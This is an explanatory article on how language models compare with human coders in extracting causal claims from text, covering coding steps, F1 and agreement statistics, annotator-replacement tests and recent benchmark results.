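# How well language models extract causal claims from text compared with human coders

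## What a causal claim is and how its extraction is scored

Researchers in many fields read texts to find out what people think causes what. Evaluators read interviews with farmers or patients to learn what the interviewees think changed their lives. Political scientists read committee minutes, and people who model fisheries or health systems read reports and papers. They all collect causal claims. A causal claim is a statement in a text that one thing influences another, whether or not it is true. A coder reads the text and records its claims using a codebook, which lists the labels and rules to apply. Until recently most coders were people. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now process a set of interviews in minutes that would take a person days, and a growing number of studies compare them with human coders.

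A coder records each claim as a link, an arrow from one factor (the cause) to another (the effect). Links that share factors form a network called a causal map. Powell, Copestake and Remnant (2023), in *Causal mapping for evaluators*, define the arrow as meaning only that someone believes the first factor in some sense influences the second.

### Recording a claim is not endorsing it

*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* (Hagen, Allein and Potthast, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance report that attributes a pump failure to an overheated motor. A coder who records this link has established that the report's author made the claim. Determining whether overheating really does break pumps takes evidence from outside the report. An engineer could also ignore the report, collect sensor readings from a few hundred pumps, and try to infer statistically which variables affect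 which others. Statisticians call that causal discovery or causal inference, and it need not involve any text.

Recording, judging and inferring are three separate tasks, and the comparison between models and human coders concerns recording. Recording is scored against the text, so it is correct to record a false claim that the text makes, and adding a link that the text lacks is an error even if the link is true.

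Hagen, Allein and Potthast built a map of claims from 807,335 post titles in Reddit's science forum. It contains 143 pairs of events for which one title asserts a causal relationship and another denies it. For example, one person posted that exercise can prevent depression, and another that it doesn't help. A scientific model of depression would have to resolve that contradiction, but a record of claims ought to contain both. Hagen and colleagues also point out that two older and much larger collections include the claim that vaccines cause autism. The claim belongs in a record of what people wrote, but a user of the collection may mistake it for medical knowledge. These collections make that mistake easier because they mostly left out the denials.

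The field's terminology is confusing. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) uses "causal discovery" for extracting cause-and-effect pairs from text. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model generates causal statements from what it learned in training, without source texts. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, reserve the term "semantic causality" for relations that a given text expresses or implies, and their survey does not cover discovery and inference. A good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence of good performance on the others.

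A map of causal claims looks exactly like a map of causes in the world, so even people who know the difference find it hard to keep in mind. Fu and Barbrook-Johnson (2025), in *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps*, extracted maps from documents for use in policy analysis. The individual links were sensible, but the structure of the maps reflected which topics get attention in the literature rather than how the causes work. Powell, Copestake and Remnant suggest treating a causal map as a store of evidence to be weighed later.

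### Which sentences count

No definition settles every case. Hagen, Deckers and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Counterclaims in Causality Extraction from Text*, observe that people usually recognise a causal statement at once but struggle to explain why it is causal. They rely on tests that Grivaz devised for coders in 2010. The effect must not come before the cause, must be less likely without the cause, and must only rarely be able to bring about the cause. Rewording the sentence as "A causes B" also helps. "It is a triangle because it has three sides" contains "because" but fails, since having three sides does not bring a triangle about.

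Codebooks differ on what counts as a causal claim. The annotators for the pairwise benchmark accepted only what the text states as fact, so they excluded "Scientists believe X causes Y", and they marked doubtful cases as non-causal. *Identifying attributions of causality in political text* (2025) requires both cause and effect to appear explicitly within one sentence. Codebooks also differ on denials. The 2025 paper on counterclaims mentions a dataset whose coders were instructed to tag a statement that a policy "did not improve the situation" as a causal claim, whereas the paper would record it as a denial of one.

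These choices are defensible for particular purposes, but because of them a model can lose marks on one dataset for an answer that earns marks on another. A rule against reported beliefs also excludes much of the material needed to map who believes what.

### Coding a passage step by step

Here is an invented passage of three sentences:

> Managers wanted to beat a rival to market, so they cut the testing period to two weeks. Because the trials were so short, several faults went unnoticed. Those defects made some units overheat and others shut down without warning, and they led to many refund requests.

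The coder begins by finding the claims. Each of the three sentences contains at least one, marked by words such as "so", "because" and "made". If the writer had replaced "so" with a full stop, the first claim would have been implicit. *A Survey on Extraction of Causal Relations from Natural Language Text* (Yang, Han and Poon, 2021) uses that term for claims where no clear causal word marks the link and readers must supply it from background knowledge. The one-sentence rule for political text would also have excluded that claim.

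Next the coder marks which words state the cause and which state the effect. In the first sentence, the cause is the wish to beat a rival and the effect is the cut in testing. In the last sentence, the cause is "those defects", a phrase that makes sense only with the sentence before it.

Each marked phrase then needs a label that a reader can understand without the passage. The first cause could be labelled "pressure to launch early" and its effect "amount of testing". Labelling can alter a phrase's meaning. When Hagen and colleagues had a language model rewrite phrases from the Reddit titles as self-contained descriptions, the model changed dogs in training to sniff urine for cancer into dogs in training to sniff out explosives.

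Each causal link also has a direction and a polarity. The direction runs from cause to effect, whatever the word order. The polarity is whether, according to the writer, a rise in the cause raises the effect (positive) or lowers it (negative). The link from "amount of testing" to "undetected faults" is negative because more testing would have meant fewer missed faults. This is easy to get wrong because the sentence is about short trials.

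Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *From text to map*, ran into this problem with their System Dynamics Bot, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to draw causal loop diagrams. These are causal maps with polarities that show feedback loops. Given a text in which delays make a product "less attractive" and so reduce orders, an early version wrongly recorded a negative link from attractiveness to orders. They fixed this by checking every link against four statements: raising X raises Y, lowering X lowers Y, raising X lowers Y, and lowering X raises Y. The link is positive if the first two hold and negative if the last two do.

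Some coders leave polarity out on principle. The software firm Causal Map, where Powell works, argues in a working paper that ordinary speakers rarely have variables in mind. If one person is tired because it was hot and another because it was cold, a single factor called "temperature" doesn't capture what either meant. A coder who takes this view would write "testing period cut → faults unnoticed" without adding polarity. That stays closer to the wording, but without further coding, nobody can calculate from such a map what more testing would do.

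The coder now merges labels that mean the same thing. "Testing period" and "trials" become one factor, as do "faults" and "defects"; otherwise the passage would yield three disconnected fragments. The System Dynamics Bot proposes mergers by comparing numerical representations of the labels' meanings, and a user confirms them. Merging calls for more judgement than any other step. For example, the coder must decide whether overheating and sudden shutdowns are two factors or one called "device failures". Powell and colleagues warn that such choices affect any later count. "Improved health" may be the most-mentioned factor in a set of interviews but lose that rank when someone splits it into child health and adult health.

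The last step is to draw the map. Pressure to launch early leads to less testing, less testing leads to undetected faults, and undetected faults lead to both device failures and refund requests. One writer made all these claims, so a reader may follow the chain from end to end. Chains that combine claims from several sources are riskier. Powell and colleagues imagine a pig farmer whose compensation for diseased pigs left him with more cash, and a wheat farmer who spent extra cash on seed. Joining the two links suggests that compensation for pig disease leads people to buy seed, which neither farmer said.

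The System Dynamics Bot also asks the model in a follow-up question whether the text implies any closed loops, and adds links to complete them. That is reasonable for someone building a simulation, but it borders on inferring claims rather than recording them. For example, refunds might well increase the pressure to rush out the next product, but nothing in the passage supports that arrow, so a coder who draws it is no longer just recording what the text says.

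### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a human coder and a model have both coded the passage. The model is scored against the human's coding, which is called the reference coding.

| Link | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| pressure to launch early → amount of testing (negative) | yes | yes |
| amount of testing → undetected faults (negative) | yes | yes |
| undetected faults → refund requests (positive) | yes | yes |
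| undetected faults → device failures (positive) | yes | no |
| undetected faults → overheating (positive) | no | yes |
| undetected faults → sudden shutdowns (positive) | no | yes |

The human has four links, the model five, and three match. Precision is the share of the model's links that are correct, 3/5 = 0.60. Recall is the share of the reference links that the model found, 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

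F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, which makes the score hard to game. The human drew four of the 20 possible arrows between the five factors in their map, so a model that drew all 20 would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average would be 0.60, while F1 is 0.33. Plain accuracy, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are right, would be a much worse measure. The seven labels in the table allow 42 arrows, so a model that drew none would be right about 38 of them and score 0.90.

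In the last three rows, the model found what the human found but split "device failures" into the two kinds of failure that the passage mentions. If the scorer lets one broad label match two narrow ones, all five of the model's links are correct, no reference link is missing, and precision, recall and F1 rise to 1.00. Hagen and colleagues used an intermediate rule to score the phrases that their system marked. They paired each one with at most one reference phrase, so that two answers could not both count as matches for the same item. Under that rule, one of the two narrow links here is correct and the other is wrong, which gives a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89.

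The same two codings thus score 0.67, 0.89 or 1.00, depending on the matching rule. An F1 score is of very little use without its matching rule, and comparing scores from two papers that use different rules is even less useful.

Scorers also have to decide how much credit to give a link with the wrong polarity. *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (Berijanian, Dork and colleagues, 2024) gives a link half credit when its factors match but its polarity is wrong. If the model had marked the link from testing to faults as positive, its F1 under strict label matching would be 0.44 with no credit for that link, 0.63 with half credit and 0.67 if the scorer ignored polarity.

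They also asked whether such scores agree with people's sense of which coding is better. For each of 20 short passages, members of the team ranked rival codings, some by people and some by small open models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral). Exact-match F1 rankings had an average correlation of 0.016 with the human rankings, which is essentially none. The best of the softer measures reached 0.415. Most of that improvement came from the half credit for wrong polarity, since tolerance for different wording alone never got beyond 0.152. The experiment is small, the team judged the codings itself, and the 95% interval around the best figure runs from 0.22 to 0.61. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into small differences in F1.

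Two other reporting practices can mislead. Some studies report only recall, which does not penalize extra links. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues, for example, report the share of reference links that their program captured, but in one of their own examples it also drew a redundant arrow directly from delivery delay to production capacity. Other studies split the work into stages and score each separately. In the Reddit project, F1 for deciding how two events relate was between 0.89 and 0.97, but the model started with the correct phrases from human annotators. Scores for finding the phrases were between 0.70 and 0.73.

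All these scores depend on the reference coding, which is one reading of the text. If the human in the example had split "device failures" in two, the model would have scored 1.00 under the strictest rule. Researchers therefore also measure how far human coders agree with one another, usually with statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

### From hand coding to prompted models

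Political scientists began coding causal claims systematically in the 1970s. Robert Axelrod's *Structure of Decision* (1976) collected studies of how politicians reasoned, including the British Eastern Committee of 1918 and Gouverneur Morris at the American Constitutional Convention. Coders divided documents into causes, linkages and effects, following rules in an appendix by Margaret Tucker Wrightson. Management researchers soon adopted the idea, and one early study drew and combined causal maps for members of a jazz orchestra in Utrecht. In 2012 Kim and Andersen published a procedure for deriving causal loop diagrams from text by hand, which Hosseinichimeh and colleagues call rigorous and labour-intensive.

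Computer scientists instead started with single sentences. Their early programs looked for word patterns. One of them, COATIS, searched French texts for 23 causal verbs and reached a precision of 85%, according to Yang and colleagues. Another searched 150 years of news headlines with a precision of 70% and a recall of 10%, which means that most of what it found was right but it missed nine claims in ten. Later programs, called classifiers, learned from sentences in which people had already marked the causes and effects. The first labelled sets were small. A shared competition in 2007 offered 220 examples of cause and effect, and its successor in 2010 had 1,331. In *Pipeline for modeling causal beliefs from natural language* (2023), Priniski, Verma and Morstatter trained RoBERTa-XL, a language model that labels text rather than writing it, on 4,450 sentences. It reached an F1 of 0.87 on a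 test set from the 2010 competition. They then ran it on 6,000 tweets about Covid-19 vaccines and joined the 408 claims it found into a network.

Prompted language models do not need a training set. The researcher writes the codebook into the instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and the model returns a list of links. In a test with GPT-4, Causal Map required a verbatim quotation for every claim and told the model to ignore hypotheticals and wishes. To change the codebook, the researcher edits the instructions, whereas a trained classifier would need newly labelled sentences. Hagen, Allein and Potthast still used small trained models to extract the claims for their 2026 map, and they cite recent evidence that such models remain competitive with large ones, particularly on implicit and complex claims.

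## How far human coders agree with one another

An F1 of 0.70 against a human's coding can mean that a model is poor or that it is about as good as a person. If a second human using the same codebook would score 0.95 against the first, the model is missing or inventing many causal claims in places where people would agree. If the second human would score only 0.68, the model already matches the first coder as well as another person would, and raising its score much further would mostly mean imitating that coder's habits.

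Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts*, had six coders decide whether sentences from requirements documents, which describe what a planned system must do, express a causal relation. The coders had attended a workshop on the question and used a written guideline. Two of the six coded each of 3,000 sentences. The pairs agreed that 499 sentences were causal and 2,034 were not, and disagreed on the other 467. Treating either coder in each pair as the reference gives the other an F1 of 0.68 on the causal sentences.

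### Correcting for chance

The same coders agreed on 84% of the sentences, which sounds much better than 0.68. But most of that agreement concerns sentences that neither coder thought causal, and two people labelling at random would also agree on many of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random.

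Suppose two coders read 100 sentences. Both call 20 causal and 60 non-causal, and each coder alone calls 10 of the other 20 causal. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder called 30 sentences causal, so by chance both would say "causal" for 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the sentences and "non-causal" for 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

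Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.20 in the example, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were randomly shuffled. The two coders produced 200 labels, 60 causal and 140 non-causal. Two of these labels picked at random differ with probability 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199) = 0.42, so alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful with larger teams because it works for any number of coders and allows for items that some of them skipped. It can also treat a disagreement between "moderate" and "strong" as less serious than one between "none" and "strong".

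Both statistics depend heavily on how common causal claims are. If the coders had agreed on 5 causal and 75 non-causal sentences and still disagreed on the other 20, with each coder marking 10 of them as causal, raw agreement would again be 0.80, but kappa would fall to 0.22.

Fischbach and colleagues' coders also recorded whether each of the 499 causal sentences contained a marker such as "if" or "because". They agreed on 93% of the sentences, yet kappa was 0.02, an extreme case of what statisticians call the kappa paradox. Fischbach and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less affected by lopsided labels, and it came to 0.93. But of the 35 sentences that at least one coder judged to have no marker, both coders judged only one that way. Kappa is therefore more informative than AC1 for anyone who wants to collect unmarked claims.

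### Agreement on whether a claim is there

Most published figures on agreement come from teams building datasets. In *The Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022), five trained coders marked sentences from news about protests as causal or not. For *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two coders read each of 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts. *The BECauSE Corpus 2.0* (Dunietz, Levin and Carbonell, 2017) compares two coders who searched 260 sentences for the words that express causation. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on explaining news events, for which three annotators graded pairs of events.

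| Material | Coders per item | Decision | Raw agreement | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements documents | 2 | Is the sentence causal? | 0.84 | kappa 0.58 |
| PubMedCausal | 2 | Does the passage contain a causal claim? | 0.90 | kappa 0.48 |
| Causal News Corpus | usually 2 to 5 | Is the sentence causal? | not given | alpha 0.35 |
| SemEval-2026 Task 12 | 3 | No, moderate or strong causal relation? | not given | alpha 0.51 |
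| BECauSE 2.0 | 2 | Which words express causation? | not given | F1 0.77 |

Trained coders with written rules thus reach a kappa or alpha between 0.35 and 0.58 on these decisions, a range conventionally called fair to moderate. It is hard to see from the raw figures how often coders disagree on the claims themselves. If the two PubMedCausal coders flagged similar numbers of passages, their figures imply that only a little over a third of the passages flagged by at least one coder were flagged by both. For the requirements sentences, the share is about half.

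The SemEval alpha of 0.51 is only indirect evidence of how well people agree when they record what a text claims. The annotators had to decide from news reports whether one event directly caused another, which is partly a judgement about the world. For example, if a region floods after prolonged heavy rain, the rain counts as a direct cause and global warming is background. GPT-4.1 had already extracted the events, and three language models had scored every pair. The organizers used the spread of those scores to pick out uncertain cases before people judged the remaining pairs. These steps may have made the annotators' task easier.

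The protest news corpus has the lowest agreement, and its history suggests some reasons. Tan and colleagues revised their guidelines after discussions with the coders, and alpha rose from 0.30 in the second round to 0.48 in the third. The guidelines had settled by the fourth round, but the coders had a much larger batch to read, and alpha fell to 0.26. One coder accounted for most of the drop, and without that person's labels alpha would have been 0.39. In the last two rounds, alpha was 0.37 and 0.49.

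Untrained people did far worse. Tan and colleagues put 50 of the sentences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and collected five votes on each. Kappa was 0.016. Experts had labeled half the sentences causal, and the workers' majority vote matched the expert labels 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The workers had the manual but nobody to discuss it with, and the experts themselves had disagreed on about half the sentences. Even so, a comparison of a model with humans needs to specify whether those humans were experts or untrained workers.

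### Where coders part

Some disagreements are about whether the text makes a causal claim. "After I drank some water, I felt much better" states an order of events and suggests a cause. "Let" can mean making something possible or merely giving permission. Dunietz and colleagues found 210 places in the first version of their corpus where causation overlapped with another meaning and coders had to choose arbitrarily. In the second version, coders could record both meanings, and agreement on the causal words rose from an F1 of 0.70 to 0.77, though some of the increase may be due to chance. Some cases remained borderline, such as "For us to succeed, we all have to cooperate", which can mean that cooperation brings success or, with the causation reversed, that wanting success makes people cooperate.

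Leaving hard cases out of a codebook can raise agreement. BECauSE excludes claims without a causal word, such as "He left. He wasn't feeling well." The protest news corpus includes implicit claims within a sentence, which probably explains part of its lower agreement. Researchers studying what people believe may reasonably accept lower agreement, because speakers often leave causal words out.

Coders who find the same claim may still mark different words. In "The bombing created panic among villagers", one coder might mark the effect as "panic" and another as "panic among villagers". An exact-match rule counts this as a disagreement, while a rule that credits shared words gives it an F1 of 0.50. *Event Causality Identification with Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Caselli and colleagues, 2022) reports both measures for the causes, effects and signal words that coders marked in protest news. For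 the same codings, exact agreement was 7%, word overlap 27% and alpha 0.46.

Reported phrase agreement is much higher in the other two corpora. Dunietz and colleagues report that coders of BECauSE marked exactly the same cause in 89% of cases and the same effect in 86%. In PubMedCausal, overlap was 0.92 for causes and 0.85 for effects. But both teams calculated these figures only for claims they could match between the two coders, so a claim that one coder missed lowers the detection score but doesn't affect the phrase score. If errors at each step in BECauSE were independent, full agreement on the causal words, the cause and the effect would be roughly 0.77 × 0.89 × 0.86 = 0.59.

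Coders also have trouble deciding how broad to make a factor. In the causal requirements sentences, they disagreed in about 24% of cases on whether there was a single cause, and equally often on whether there was a single effect. Kappa was 0.26 for causes and 0.36 for effects. Fischbach and colleagues suspect that some coders split a cause or effect into several parts that others kept whole. The invented passage about the rushed product involves the same choice, between coding "device failures" as one factor and coding "overheating" and "sudden shutdowns" as two.

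That passage also shows how coders can differ over indirect effects. In it, the defects made units overheat or shut down, "and they led to many refund requests". One coder may read "they" as the defects and draw an arrow from undetected faults to refund requests. Another may decide that customers wanted refunds because their devices had failed, and draw the arrow from device failures. A third may draw both. All three have understood the story, but an exact comparison of links would count their differences as errors. Fischbach and colleagues asked their coders whether a sentence contained a chain, in which the effect of one relation is the cause of the next. Both coders saw a chain in nine of the 49 sentences where at least one did.

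### Causal maps have no list of items

Kappa requires a fixed list of items on which each coder made a decision, such as the sentences in a text. Someone who reads an interview and draws a map of its causal links does not consider every possible link and reject most of them, so nobody can count the links that both coders rightly left out.

Suppose two coders each draw ten links and six are the same. Either map scores an F1 of 0.60 against the other. To calculate kappa, someone has to decide how many links were possible:

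| Links assumed possible | Links neither coder drew | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (only those that at least one coder drew) | 0 | −0.40 |
| 56 (all arrows among 8 factors) | 42 | 0.51 |
| 380 (all arrows among 20 factors) | 366 | 0.59 |

The maps are the same in every row. When the list contains only the links that were drawn, the coders seem to agree less than chance would predict. As the list grows, kappa approaches the F1 of 0.60, so there is little reason to prefer it to F1. Real coders also choose their own factors, so even the number of factors is in dispute. The approach of Dunietz and colleagues makes more sense for maps. They use F1 for finding the claims and kappa only for classifying the ones that both coders found. A reader needs both figures, because kappa alone leaves out everything that one coder missed.

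Hand-made causal maps have a longer history than labelled sentences, but they offer less to compare a model with. Kim and Andersen (2012) used transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, to develop guidelines for "systematic and reliable" coding. Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, in *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, observe that researchers who code interviews rarely report or discuss reliability. To address this, they first fix the units of text before anyone codes them. This creates a list of items and prevents disagreement about where a unit ends from being mistaken for disagreement about what it means.

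Gallhofer's 1978 study *Coders' reliability in the study of decision making concepts*, published shortly after Axelrod's book, treated these two problems separately. Four coders, including Gallhofer, read Dutch cabinet documents from 1900 to 1920 and looked for possible actions, outcomes and the values attached to them. These are not causal links, but the procedure was similar because coders split each sentence into units and then labelled the units. Gallhofer used a strict new measure of agreement for the splitting. For an example sentence that two coders divided differently, it gave an agreement of 0.42, while an existing measure gave 0.85.

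### What a settled coding leaves out

Most projects need one reference coding, so they have to settle disagreements between coders. Tan and colleagues took a majority vote on each protest sentence and let a curator break ties. Marked phrases have no obvious majority version, so the curator looked at everyone's markings and chose the final one. Kunle-John and colleagues had a panel review disputed cases.

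Settling on one label removes slips, but it also makes a 3–2 split look the same as a 5–0 vote. A model that sides with the two is then marked wrong, even though two trained people read the sentence the same way. Once coders have discussed their labels, their agreement is also weak evidence of how a new person would apply the codebook. Gallhofer's coders worked in two groups that settled their differences internally. The groups' chance-corrected agreement on labels was 0.84. It rose to 0.92 when they recoded the same documents two months later, but was 0.86 on new documents. Most of the groups' improvement therefore did not carry over to new text, although individual coders did get closer to the jointly agreed labels.

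Comparing a model with final labels can also be misleading. Tan and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model that labels text, on their corpus. It reached an F1 of 0.81 on 311 test sentences, for which alpha among the human coders was 0.49. The gap between these figures exaggerates BERT's advantage, because labelling every sentence causal would already give an F1 of 0.72. BERT's result converts to a kappa of about 0.54. Even this comparison favours the model, because BERT was scored against final labels with many individual slips removed, while the 0.49 compares the coders with one another and includes their slips.

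Other projects drop the disputed items. SemEval-2026 Task 12 discarded the event pairs on which all three annotators differed, and *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* kept only unanimous items. In the example of 100 sentences, dropping the 20 disputed ones would raise each coder's F1 against the other from 0.67 to 1.00, so no model could score higher than the humans. A model's score on the remaining 80 sentences would also leave out the 20 on which a user most needs to know how it performs. Unanimous items are good for catching clear errors, but a score on them does not estimate performance on ordinary text.

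### Testing a model as one more coder

A fairer comparison keeps each human coder's codings separate and treats the model as one more coder. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human coders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they have all coded.

The researcher excludes one coder and measures, for each item, how well that coder's label and the model's label each match the remaining coders' labels. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model matches them at least as well as the excluded coder does, and the share on which the excluded coder matches them at least as well as the model does, with ties counting towards both. The model passes the comparison if its share is significantly higher than the coder's share minus a margin. The researcher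 repeats this for every coder, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it passes at least half of the comparisons.

The margin reflects the lower cost of a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for other skilled coders and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose an expert is closer to the other coders on 12 items out of 100, the model is closer on 5, and they tie on 83. Counting ties for both, the expert's share is 0.95 and the model's is 0.88, but the model wins with a margin of 0.2. Passing the test therefore means that a model is not much worse than a typical coder, given its lower cost.

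Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, none of them about causal claims. At least one model, with at least one prompt, passed on nine of the ten. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. Because a model can do well on one part of a codebook and poorly on another, it makes sense to test detection, labelling and polarity separately in causal coding.

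*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people code every item, which many datasets do not meet. This version repeatedly draws a random sample of the items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three labels with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the humans have an alpha of 0.50, the alpha with the model included must stay reliably above 0.45.

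The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, so even recent models often fall short of an ordinary human coder. One image dataset had independently known answers, which were used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

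The test result means little if the human coders barely agree, because the allowed loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and all the corpora above with a kappa or alpha would meet that threshold. The test also cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with all the human coders, such as reading "after" as "because of".

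The bigger obstacle for causal coding is that both tests, in their standard form, need three coders per item, while PubMedCausal, BECauSE and the requirements study each compared two. The tests would also need some adaptation for free-form maps. Calderon and colleagues allow any similarity score for answers that are not simple labels, so a researcher could treat each passage as an item and use the F1 between two people's lists of links as the score. Three people would then have to map the same 50 to 100 passages independently, and the researcher would have to keep all three maps of each passage.

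## Finding causes and effects in single sentences

Most tests that compare models with human coders use texts of one to five sentences. They split the work into detection (deciding whether a text makes a causal claim) and extraction (marking the words that state the cause and the effect). The two need separate scores because a model can rank first at one and last at the other.

A causal claim is easy to find when a word signals it, as in "The fracture was caused by the fall," and harder when no word does, as in "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose." In the second example, the cause and effect are also in different sentences, so a program that reads one sentence at a time will miss the claim. A sentence can also make more than one claim, as in "A causes B and C," and a model has to find both. Signal words can also appear where there is no causal claim, as in "The cause of the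 rash is unknown." Because most sentences in ordinary text make no causal claim, even a model with a low false alarm rate will produce many false alarms.

Researchers usually work from a short list of causal signals, such as "because", "due to" and "leads to", so sentences labelled as having no signal word often still state causation explicitly. One of the benchmarks below treats "Smoking damages the lungs" as unmarked, although the verb makes the causation plain. A model can therefore do well on "implicit" claims without inferring anything the text leaves unstated.

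### Deciding whether there is a claim

In *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts*, published in January 2026, Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues tested 13 open models from 2023 to 2025, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the values learned in training). The test items came from 12 existing datasets. Eight coders who had scored at least 83% on a screening test labelled the items under strict rules, and the team kept only those on which everyone agreed.

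DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was best at detection, with a score of 49.57%. This score averages the benchmark's own measure of success, not F1, so a value near 50% doesn't mean the model performed at chance. Its F1 was between 0.64 and 0.88, depending on the type of item and the prompt. The table shows the model's results when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with counts calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

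| Type of item | Claims found | False alarms | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, signal word | 345 of 382 | 195 of 347 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| One sentence, no signal word | 84 of 99 | 59 of 222 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Several sentences, signal word | 77 of 90 | 26 of 35 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Several sentences, no signal word | 19 of 21 | 3 of 22 | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The model found 85% to 90% of the causal claims in every row, so its recall hardly changed when claims lacked signal words or crossed sentence boundaries. It was worse at rejecting non-causal items. In the two rows with signal words, these items contain a causal word but make no causal claim, and the model labeled more than half of them causal. In the third row, a program that called every item causal would have scored higher than the model.

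These counts support Anuyah and colleagues' conclusion that models rely heavily on signal words. For their best detector, the counts don't support the paper's statement that models generally did better on explicit claims within one sentence. The high F1 in the last row is weak evidence because the row has only 43 items.

Many of the other models scored far lower, often because they gave no usable answer. Llama-3.2-3B answered at most 7 of the 729 items in the first row, whichever prompt it received. The version trained to follow instructions answered 611 with the plainest prompt and reached an F1 of 0.66. So the benchmark largely measures whether a small model can stick to an output format.

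It also contains far more causal claims than ordinary text does. PubMedCausal, which Kunle-John and colleagues released in May 2026, has a more realistic proportion. Its 30,000 passages come from abstracts that matched the search term "causality", but only 3,945 of the passages (13%) make a causal claim by the project's rules. Anuyah led this project too, so the two datasets share some assumptions about what counts as a claim.

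The team used half the passages for training and half for testing. PubMedBERT, a small model pretrained on medical abstracts, was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.74. The best prompted model, Llama-3.3-70B, reached 0.41. It found 64% of the passages with claims, but it flagged about 4,190 passages in total, roughly 2,930 of them wrongly, for a precision of 0.30.

Much of that low score comes from how few of the test passages were causal. Llama wrongly flagged about 23% of the non-causal passages, and PubMedBERT wrongly flagged 4%. If the test had contained equal numbers of causal and non-causal passages, the same error rates would have given Llama an F1 of 0.69 and PubMedBERT 0.84, narrowing the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.15. Anyone choosing a model from published scores therefore needs to know what share of the test items were causal and how that compares with their own material.

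PubMedBERT found 84% of the causal passages that contained at least one explicitly marked claim, but only 50% of those whose claims were all implicit. A researcher who used it to filter documents would therefore get a set that overrepresents texts with explicit causal wording, such as "because".

### Marking the cause and the effect

Extraction tests usually start from texts known to contain a claim. In the January benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did best, with an average success rate of 47% over eight types of item:

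| Type of item | One pair | Several pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence, signal word | 43% | 24% |
| One sentence, no signal word | 51% | 37% |
| Several sentences, signal word | 71% | 34% |
| Several sentences, no signal word | 60% | 58% |

The best extractor did much worse only on texts with several cause-and-effect pairs, although the paper's abstract says performance also "plummeted" on implicit claims and on claims that cross sentences. It did better on single sentences without a signal word than on those with one, and better still when a single pair was spread over several sentences. However, the types of item came from different mixtures of datasets, so these differences may reflect the subject matter or the writing as much as the structure of the claims.

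When a signal word was present, all 13 models had lower success rates on sentences with several cause-effect pairs than on sentences with one. Part of the drop is expected because the benchmark counts a success only when a model extracts every pair. A model that gets each pair right 43% of the time, independently, would get both of two pairs right only 18% of the time. Qwen's success rate was 24%, which is no evidence that a second pair makes it less accurate on each one.

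PubMedCausal scores extraction by F1, which gives credit for each cause-effect pair found. Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B scored higher on passages with several pairs than on passages with one, while two small Llama models scored lower.

Unanswered items affect extraction scores even more than detection scores. In the top left cell of the table, Qwen was right on 62% of the items it answered, but only 43% when unanswered items count as failures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the best model at detection, had the worst average extraction score, 2.5%. With the step-by-step prompt on single marked pairs, it answered only 114 items and got 71% of those right. Anuyah and colleagues suspect that its reasoning reached the output limit before it gave an answer. The 2.5% score is a reason to be wary of that set-up, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model can recognise a cause.

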